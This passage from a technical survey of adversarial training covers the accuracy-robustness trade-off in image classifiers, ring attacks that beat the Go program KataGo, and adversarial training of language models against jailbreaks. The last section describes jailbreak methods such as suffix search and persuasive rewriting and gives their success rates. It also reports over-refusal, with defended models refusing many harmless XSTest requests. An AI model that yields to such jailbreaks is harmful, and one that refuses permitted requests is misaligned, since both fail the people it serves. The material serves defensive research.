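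In a follow-up, *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the training attack for CIFAR-10 images near the decision boundary. These were images that the network classified correctly, but that a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, was enough to make it misclassify. Reducing the attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, made almost no difference to the network's final robustness but did affect its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

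Training with full-strength attacks on these boundary images therefore seems to reduce accuracy without improving robustness, which supports the methods that use smaller perturbations near the boundary. The lack of any effect on robustness is not very surprising, because a network fooled by a change of 0.8/255 is unlikely to become robust to 8/255 on the same image. There may also have been too few of these images to affect the average much.

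Wang and colleagues kept the smaller perturbation for boundary images and added a second component, which makes two versions of each training image, for example by cropping it differently, attacks both and blends the two attacked versions. They train the network so that its prediction for the blended image matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. They report better trade-offs than four standard methods and 14 related ones on the same three datasets.

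### How much of the distortion comes from the labels

If one-hot labels were the main problem, softer labels or a loss that does not use labels should remove most of it. Cheng and colleagues collected published results for large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, which allow a first comparison. In the table, "instance-adaptive" is a method from Balaji and colleagues that gives each image its own radius. Max-margin training, from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), sets each image's radius to its current margin, so that training concentrates on the boundary.

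| Training method | Target for the attacked image | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no attack | none | 95.9% | 0% |
| PGD | one-hot label | fixed | 87.3% | 52.7% |
| Instance-adaptive | one-hot label | per image | 91.3% | 48.5% |
| Max-margin | one-hot label | per image | 84.4% | 47.2% |
| TRADES | prediction for the clean image | fixed | 84.2% | 56.4% |
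| Customized | softened label | per image | 93.5% | 73.4% |

The PGD attacks used different numbers of steps, so small differences in the last column mean little. Gradient masking probably inflates the final figure.

Changing only the radius did not improve both clean and robust accuracy. Instance-adaptive training gained four points of clean accuracy over PGD training but lost about four points under attack, as we would expect if it simply used weaker attacks on some training images. Cheng and colleagues also tested per-image radii and softened labels separately on a smaller network. Neither raised robust accuracy much alone, but the combination did. Their tests probably overstate the combined method's robustness, so they are weak evidence that softening the labels caused the improvement.

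TRADES is a better test of whether one-hot labels cause the loss of clean accuracy. If the network is 60% confident that a clean image shows a cat, the robustness term in TRADES encourages 60% confidence on the attacked image too, whereas PGD training encourages 100%. Even without the requirement for full confidence at the edge of the ball, clean accuracy was three points lower than with PGD training. A large loss of clean accuracy can therefore occur without one-hot labels on the attacked images. The comparison does not prove that the robustness term is more harmful than PGD training, because the result depends on the weighting of the two terms in TRADES.

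Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy supports the same conclusion. Their loss already contains the TRADES robustness term, and they reduce the excess margin by adding more labelled examples outside the ball. A loss that only encourages similar predictions for clean and attacked images does not stop the boundary from moving too far, because only training examples from other classes can do that, and they may be far away.

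The same reasoning applies to contrastive losses, which use no class labels. They train a network to represent two versions of the same image similarly and different images differently. If one of the two versions is an adversarial example, the training still relies on the assumption, as TRADES does, that the class is the same throughout the perturbation ball. This conclusion is based on the form of the loss, not on measured margins.

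*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) keeps the original labels but lets the network put clean and attacked images in separate classes. It found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images consistently failed to fit into the same class as their originals, across various training methods. It therefore adds a dummy class for each real one. The network can classify an attacked cat as either "cat" or "dummy cat", and the program converts "dummy cat" back to "cat". This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The required final answer is still the original label for every allowed perturbation, so the gain suggests that part of the difficulty comes from grouping clean and attacked images together inside the network.

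More data can also reduce the distortion, even if the extra images have no human labels. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model where each class is a cloud of random points in d dimensions. Robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, and a number of unlabelled points proportional to √d can close the gap. A classifier trained on a few labelled points supplies the missing labels. The theorem assumes that the unlabelled points are new, but their practical method uses altered copies of the labelled images. The theorem therefore does not explain their results.

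In a more practical setting, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli added real images labelled by a classifier and made other training improvements at the same time. A network of similar size then reached 89.0% clean accuracy and 57.7% robust accuracy, about four and nine points higher than their network trained without extra data. With synthetic images instead, the figures were 86.9% and 57.1%. The loss still included helper examples and the original assumption about the ball, so much of the damage in the smaller experiment probably came from too few images and weaker training.

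## How much ordinary accuracy is lost, and whether it has to be

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Extra data and better training methods reduce this loss but haven't eliminated it. Most papers don't report the size of the loss, because they compare robust networks only with other robust networks. Bunzel compared the 186 models in *VanillaBench* with ordinary networks and found average gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm. Theorists disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable, mostly because they make different assumptions about the data.

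### The gap in 186 published models

For each robust model, Bunzel looked up the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a similar one if there was no exact match. The last column compares the robust models with the best ordinary network of any architecture.

| Dataset and attack | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to matched networks | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary network |
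|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

On CIFAR-10, networks robust to L∞ attacks misclassify about 12.5% of unaltered images, compared with about 5% for their ordinary counterparts. At least three robust models in the catalogue classify unaltered images more accurately than their ordinary counterparts, but by 0.4 percentage points at most.

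Many of the matches are rough, because 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match are compared with a similar architecture rather than the same one. This probably makes the CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points too high. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. The match would then have a clean accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the figure that Bunzel gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The 14.0 points from exact matches is a safer estimate, though it comes from only ten models.

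Other features of the comparison probably make the gap look too small. Many of the ordinary accuracies come from the original architecture papers or older training recipes, while about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models for L∞ used extra training data. Some of Bunzel's figure captions also contradict the tables, which are more reliable. One caption gives the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, well below the mean of 87.5%.

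The catalogue ends in 2024 and leaves out the AdvXL networks. The largest of those had 83.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% for the best robust model in the catalogue. Mean clean accuracy for robust ImageNet models had already risen from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

The ten CIFAR-10 models most robust to L∞ perturbations averaged 93.7% accuracy on clean images, six points above the mean for all 98 models. Larger networks and more data improve both clean and robust accuracy, so comparing robust models only with each other can hide the trade-off between the two. The trade-off appears when robust models are compared with an ordinarily trained network of similar size and training data.

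### A task on which every accurate classifier is fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the loss can be a property of the task itself. They proved it for the artificial data that Tramèr and Boneh later borrowed, in which one strong feature matches the label with probability p and an L∞ attacker can reverse the many weak ones. If a classifier's clean error is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most

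$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 0.95, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. Without an attack, the strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, and an accurate classifier must follow the weak features there. An attacker who reverses the weak features creates the same disagreement on the other 95%, where the strong feature is right and following the weak features gives the wrong answer. For every unattacked input the classifier gets right by following the weak features over the strong one, it therefore gets 19 attacked inputs wrong.

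The theorem covers every possible classifier, and more training data would not help. But in this example a classifier has to give up only a little clean accuracy, less than five points, to become fully robust. It would lose nearly all its robustness by gaining those last few points.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. When they trained ordinary classifiers on a subset of the pixels, adding less informative pixels to the subset raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

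Critics of this explanation point out that people recognise slightly altered photographs without trouble, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks also use fragile features that people ignore. Bartoldson and colleagues' human results on CIFAR-10 support this reply. They put human accuracy under attack at about 90%, far above any network's robust accuracy but below the clean accuracy of ordinary networks. Human performance therefore shows that much better robustness is possible, but not that it is compatible with clean accuracy of 95% or more.

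### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumed that robust and accurate classifiers exist and asked whether current classifiers are too simple to be both. In his first example, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51.

Suppose there are 100,000 values, each +1 or −1. A linear classifier that adds them up and checks the sign is almost never wrong, because the total averages 2,000 in the right direction and typically varies by only about 316. But an L∞ attacker with a radius of 0.5 can shift the total by 50,000. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely, because no permitted change can move a value past zero. The threshold filters in Mądry's MNIST network work similarly.

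Rounding is not a linear operation, so no linear classifier can copy this defence. For linear rules that add up some chosen subset of the values, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{error under attack}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\;\ge\;1$$

where γ is a positive constant. As the clean error approaches zero, the error under attack approaches 100%. Using more values averages out the noise but also gives the attacker more values to change. The trade-off is real for these rules, although the task itself does not require it.

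A single rounding step adds little complexity, so Nakkiran built a second example where robustness is much harder to achieve. Each input contains a string of bits z and an extra value that reveals the label g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the extra value and always be right. An attacker can erase that value with a small change, leaving the classifier to compute g from z. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it is exponentially more complex than the ordinary one.

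Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests that one too hard for networks of a certain size would be more realistic. The examples prove that simplicity can cause a trade-off, but they are not evidence that it does so for photographs. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks became more robust, up to a point, which fits the idea.

### Classes that are far apart

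A classifier can be both robust and accurate if the classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 for training images, almost seven times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031, and 0.220 for test images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance for training images was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

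They then proved that such data allow perfect robustness. If X_i is the set of all inputs in class i, the classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\;\mathrm{dist}(x,X_i)$$

which picks the class that contains the nearest input. Suppose every pair of classes is at least 2r apart. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the prediction cannot change. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. On this view, the example from Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic because its classes overlap. Its weak features have a bell-shaped distribution with no limits, so every value can occur in either class.

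Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument, which is that they measured distances in datasets, while the theorem requires the distance between all possible inputs from different classes. Two photographs can also be far apart in L∞ distance because of a large difference in a single pixel. The formula also requires knowing every image in each class, but a classifier trained on a finite set has to guess the class of images far from all its examples.

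Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show how large this difficulty is. They used an L∞ radius of 0.031 and a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Under PGD, training images | Under PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

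The PGD-trained network showed almost no trade-off on the training images. It classified nearly all of them correctly and withstood attacks on more than nine in ten. On new images, its clean accuracy was ten points below the ordinary network's. The training result is evidence against the simplest version of Nakkiran's explanation, because the network was flexible enough to fit the training set robustly. It could still be too simple to represent a rule that works on all images, since memorising 50,000 examples is a different task.

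Yang and colleagues tried to improve performance on new images with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a method that trains on a mix of clean and attacked images from 92.4% to 95.2%, and its accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 55.2%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, only 1.5 points higher. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network had 86.4% clean accuracy, more than seven points below the ordinary one.

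### Too few training images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explained how robust training can hurt clean accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists and every attacked example is labelled correctly. A network with many more weights than training examples can fit those examples in many ways, and training tends to pick a simple one. Adding attacked examples changes which fit is simplest, and the new fit may be less accurate on other inputs.

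A smaller version of their linear example shows how. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and a second input value, x₂, has no effect. A learner with no data about either value picks the smallest possible weights, 0 and 0. It then receives one correct example, in which x₁, x₂ and y all equal 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are 0.5 and 0.5. The weight on x₁ has moved closer to the truth, but the weight on x₂ is now wrong. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to

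$$0.5^2\times 1+0.5^2\times 10=2.75$$

Enough examples would determine both weights, so more data eliminates this kind of loss. In Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but with more images it gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. Both trends may occur, at different amounts of data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues, which found that for small perturbations the gap in clean accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing. For perturbations large enough to change the true answer, the study found a trade-off even with unlimited data.

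Since labelled images are scarce, Raghunathan and colleagues used unlabelled ones. Their method, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary network and uses it to label the unlabelled images. A second network then trains on all the images, in clean and attacked versions. They proved that this never increases the clean error in linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a large convolutional network at a radius of 8/255.

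| Training method | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both kinds of accuracy. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fairest comparison is between its 96.4% and the PGD-trained network's 91.8%. That gap is 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 without the extra data. Half a million extra images, ten times the original amount of data, therefore removed about two-fifths of the loss from PGD training, at least with labels from an imperfect network.

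Robust training does not always reduce clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Its accuracy under such attacks rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised these figures further, to 75.1% and 95.8%. Photographs often show objects at slightly different angles and positions, so learning to ignore these differences probably helps with ordinary images too.

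*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. It studied classifiers whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, which makes a minimum level of robustness easy to prove. It attributes the difficulty of learning robust classifiers mainly to making them generalise to new inputs.

### A loss that more data cannot remove

If the classes overlap and one is more common, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) found the best possible classifier for two classes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Suppose each input is a single number. The common class makes up 80% of inputs and is centred on −1, the rare class is centred on 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns every number above some threshold to the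 rare class.

An attacker with radius ε moves each input towards the threshold. This has the same effect as moving the two centres inwards, to −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε. Each number then provides less evidence about its class, so the best rule relies more on which class is common. The best threshold is

$$c(\varepsilon)=\frac{\ln(0.8/0.2)}{2(1-\varepsilon)}=\frac{\ln 4}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

A radius of 0.5 doubles the threshold.

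| | Best rule without attacks | Best rule at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Clean error, all inputs | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Clean error, common class | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Clean error, rare class | 38% | 65% |
| Error under attack, all inputs | 20.8% | 18.6% |

The overall clean error rises by only 2.5 points, but the increase comes entirely from the rare class. The robust rule misclassifies nearly two-thirds of the rare class, while making fewer mistakes on the common class than the ordinary rule does. Neither rule does well under attack. A rule that always picks the common class has an error of 20%, which is lower than the ordinary rule's and only slightly higher than the robust rule's.

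Dobriban and colleagues proved that for any classifier on such data, some threshold rule does at least as well on both clean and attacked inputs. A neural network of any size, even with unlimited data, would therefore face the same trade-off. Nakkiran's explanation does not apply here, because a more complex classifier would do no better.

If the two classes are equally common, ln(1) = 0 and the threshold stays at zero for any radius below 1. The same rule is then best with and without attacks, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy, although the attacker still causes more errors. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so class imbalance doesn't explain its accuracy gap. Imbalance matters more in applications where one class is rare, because accuracy on that class could fall sharply with little change in overall accuracy.

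With three classes, the loss can be more abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues give an example where the outer classes each make up 35% of inputs and the middle one 30%. The best ordinary classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. At a large enough radius, the most robust classifier never predicts that class, because dropping it removes one of the places where an attacker can cause errors. A small change in the radius or the class shares can make the classifier stop predicting the middle class.

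### Adversarial training as a penalty on boundary length

These shifts follow a general pattern. For two classes, *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) showed that the error under attack splits into two parts. If A is the region that the classifier assigns to one class, then

$$\text{error under attack}=\text{clean error}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

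The last term is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. For a small radius, these inputs form a thin strip along the boundary. Their share is roughly ε times the boundary's length (its surface area in more than two dimensions), with more weight on stretches where inputs are common. Minimising the error under attack therefore means accepting some clean errors to get a shorter boundary, or one that runs through regions with fewer inputs.

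In the example with two Gaussian classes, the boundary is a single point, so it can't be shortened, only moved to where there are fewer inputs. The ordinary rule's error under attack is 11.2 points of clean error plus 9.6 points from inputs close to the boundary that are classified correctly until attacked. For the robust rule, the two parts are 13.7 and 4.9 points.

TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues, uses a similar split. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) point out in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* that TRADES essentially replaces the weight ε in the formula with 1/λ. This lets a developer adjust the penalty without changing the attack's radius.

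Adversarial training's penalty on boundary length need not reduce clean accuracy. Several boundaries can be equally accurate, for example if they differ only where both classes are equally likely. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proved that as the perturbation radius shrinks to zero, adversarial training selects the shortest of the equally accurate boundaries.

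*Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) describes how the best boundary changes as the radius grows from zero. With one input value, each threshold follows its own differential equation. With more values, the boundary drifts towards regions with fewer inputs. Its movement also resembles mean curvature flow, in which a curve moves fastest where it bends most sharply, so bulges shrink and corners become round. This smoothing is consistent with the flatter boundaries that Rahmati and colleagues found in an adversarially trained ImageNet network, although the theory does not model such networks directly.

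Bungert and colleagues proved the link to curvature flow for a modified form of adversarial training. This version starts with the most accurate ordinary classifier and updates it in many small steps. Each step gives more weight to inputs far from the previous boundary, which discourages large movements of the boundary. As the steps become smaller, the sequence of boundaries approaches a curvature flow, provided that the flow stays smooth. Standard adversarial training does not use these distance weights, so the proof supports the general picture but does not establish that ordinary PGD training follows a curvature flow.

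### How far the boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, used this view to limit how far robust training can move the boundary. They compared the most accurate ordinary classifier with the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack, and put no restriction on the shape of either. For two classes, the distance between the boundaries is at most

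$$C_1\,\varepsilon\;\;\text{if the ordinary boundary is smooth},\qquad C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\;\text{if it has corners}$$

where C₁ and C₀ don't depend on the radius. The theorem assumes that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other as an input moves away from the boundary.

The two cases differ because a shorter boundary has to be weighed against extra errors. Suppose the ordinary boundary is V-shaped, and rounding off the tip moves the boundary there by a distance of about r. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces the error under attack by about εr. But the classifier now gets some inputs near the tip wrong. These inputs occupy an area proportional to r², and the advantage of the correct class there is proportional to r, so the added error is proportional to r³. The two effects balance when r² is proportional to ε, so r is proportional to √ε.

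For a smooth boundary such as a circle, shrinking the radius by r also saves about εr. But it affects a strip around the whole circle, whose area is proportional to r, so the added error is proportional to r². The two balance when r is proportional to ε. If the attacker's radius ε falls to a quarter, a smooth boundary moves about a quarter as far, while a corner still moves half as far.

A small shift in the boundary can reduce accuracy very little, because inputs near the best boundary are almost as likely to belong to one class as the other. In the Gaussian example, reducing the attacker's radius from 0.5 to 0.1 brings the best threshold to 0.77, close to the best threshold of 0.69 with no attacker. The increase in clean error falls from 2.5 percentage points to 0.04.

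Morris and colleagues present their result as a complement to Nakkiran's because theirs shows that sufficiently flexible classifiers can be robust without moving the boundary far. They say the theorem from Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two theorems are still compatible. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, the attacker's radius is large enough to move the average of every weak feature from one class to the other, so it is not small compared with the distance between the classes. The strong feature in that task takes only two values, whereas Morris and colleagues assume that inputs vary continuously.

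For image classifiers, the guarantee is much weaker than the formula suggests. The constant C₁ grows in proportion to the number of input values. Multiplying the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a radius of 8/255 gives about 96. No two images are more than 1 apart in L∞ distance, so unless the rest of the constant is very small, the theorem allows the boundary to move anywhere. It is still an improvement on an earlier bound, in which the movement was proportional to

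$$\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$$

for d input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this expression is about 0.999 at the usual radius and would hardly change if the radius were ten times smaller.

A second theorem covers training on a finite sample, and the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input values. The sample must be dense enough to have examples close to every point, at a scale finer than the radius. Depending on the shape of the boundary, this takes between roughly

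$$\varepsilon^{-1.5d}\quad\text{and}\quad\varepsilon^{-3d}$$

examples. With 3,072 values and a radius of 8/255, even the smaller number has more than 6,900 digits. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so the true requirement could be far lower. But with just 20 dimensions, roughly what Salvatore and colleagues estimated for natural images of one class, the formula still gives about 10⁴⁵ examples.

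The theorem also covers only two classes. With more classes, as in the image benchmarks, three or more regions can meet at a point, and Morris and colleagues leave that case to later work. Their result makes it plausible that a small radius reduces accuracy only slightly when data are plentiful, but it gives no useful bound on the accuracy lost by the networks in Bunzel's comparison. The best evidence about those networks is still experimental, and it suggests that limited data causes much of the loss on CIFAR-10.

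## Go programs and language models, which have no natural norm

Board games and text have no natural norm for measuring an attacker's changes, but researchers have tried adversarial training on both. It still protects against only a narrow range of attacks, and it can make a Go program weaker or a language model refuse harmless requests. The computation required is a serious obstacle in Go but much less so for language models, where researchers can replace the search for attacks with methods that need little computation.

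### Strong Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go is a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any person. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although human amateurs can beat that opponent. The opponent leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the opponent can capture the whole ring.

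Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether adversarial training removes this weakness. Go should be an easy case. The rules limit what an attacker can do, and robustness does not in principle conflict with skill, because nobody can exploit a player who always makes the best move.

Tseng and colleagues examined two forms of adversarial training. KataGo's developer had used the simpler one since December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from known losing positions. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of a more demanding method. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

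To test each defended program, the researchers trained new opponents against a fixed copy of it. The table gives each opponent's training computation as a share of the defended program's total. "Visits" measure how far ahead KataGo searches before each move. The December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | Opponent | Visits | Opponent's computation | Opponent's win rate |
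|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no adversarial training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| December 2023, known positions | New, not a ring attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023, known positions | New ring attack A | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024, known positions | Ring attack A | 4,096 | 11% | 3% |
| May 2024, known positions | New ring attack B | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024, known positions | Ring attack B | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
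| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New ring attack C | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack C | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |

KataGo's developer added positions from ring attack A to its training, which cut that attack's win rate from 65% to 3%. But ring attack B, which took only 293 GPU-days of further training on V100 graphics processors, then won 75% of games. The ring attacks differ mainly in the ring's size and the stones inside it. A person would barely notice these differences and could defend against all the attacks in the same way, so KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general danger.

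Adversarial training did provide some protection. The 2022 program still lost 72% of games to the original attack when it searched 10 million visits per move, whereas the program trained for nine rounds almost always beat ring attack C at 4,096 visits. The percentages in the fourth column understate how much computing the attacks took, because they include all of KataGo's ordinary training. The nine rounds, including the adversaries, added about 6,600 GPU-days, and ring attack C took 1,401, about a fifth as many.

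Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The nine rounds of adversarial training also seem to have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. When each program used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 version won 66% of games against the defended one. The adversarial games may not be the only cause, because Tseng and colleagues also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training.

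Changing the network design did not solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They describe the mixed convolutional and transformer network from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) as more robust but still vulnerable.

### Why text has no obvious norm

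A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker cannot change a token by 1%, as they could a pixel's brightness. Counting the altered tokens is a poor measure of distance, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve its meaning.

The purpose of the defence is also different. Most adversarial training of language models aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe the usual objective, which has three parts:

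$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, ŷ is a harmful reply, and δ is the change that makes the harmful reply most likely. The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The last term trains the model to give useful replies y′ to ordinary requests x′, because without it the model may learn to refuse everything.

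As with labels in image training, the objective assumes that the refusal stays correct for every permitted change to the request.

### Searching for prompts or perturbing the model's numbers

One way to find δ is to search for real text. R2D2, a method from Mazeika and colleagues, repeatedly looks for a string of tokens that makes the harmful reply more likely when added to the request. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, so even a search guided by gradients has to test many candidates. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model to update one attacked prompt.

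Their alternative uses the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works much as it does on images. The attack can move each token's embedding within an L2 ball. Ten attack steps take 20 passes. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 300 to 700 times as many passes as the two versions of this method.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also perturbed the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They perturbed four layers, each with its own L2 limit. Their method took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

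The difference in running time is smaller. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU-hours as their method. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training a model with 7 billion weights costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with embedding attacks and $8 with activation attacks. All these methods fine-tune a model that has already been trained, so even the most expensive takes very little computation compared with the original training.

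Xhonneux and colleagues also tried training with a single attack step. On a small model, this cut the success rate of a suffix-search attack, which adds tokens to the end of a request, by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version. They tested only this attack, on 40 requests, which is too little evidence to rule out the sudden failures that single-step training can cause in image classifiers.

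These shortcuts again require choosing a norm and radius, this time for embeddings, whose values have no simple meaning for a reader. Most perturbed embeddings do not match any token, so the model trains on inputs that no user could type. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains why this can still help with real prompts. For a simplified transformer, it derives an upper bound on the error under text attacks, and this bound falls as the training radius grows.

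Experiments give less guidance on choosing the radius. Xhonneux and colleagues state that a larger radius makes a model more robust and less capable, but describe the opposite trend in their appendix. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, removed the radius and limited the attack only by its number of steps. The number and size of the steps then determine how far the embeddings can move.

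### Robustness to attacks not used in training

*MixAT* compares several training methods on the same 7-billion-weight model, Zephyr. The paper's own method rewrites harmful requests in persuasive language and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The table shows how often each of three types of attack produced a harmful reply, and how often at least one of seven attacks did. The last column covers 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, from a test called XSTest.

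| Training | Suffix search | Persuasive rewriting | Rewriting by another model | At least one of seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffix search (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding attacks | 12.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
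| Rewriting and embedding attacks | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Same, with some suffix search | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on one type of text attack gave uneven protection, as training on one norm does for images. The model trained on suffixes resisted all suffix attacks but failed on 65% of persuasively rewritten requests. Training on rewritten requests produced the reverse pattern. Training on embedding attacks gave some protection against all three text attacks, although it included none of them. Combining methods gave much more protection.

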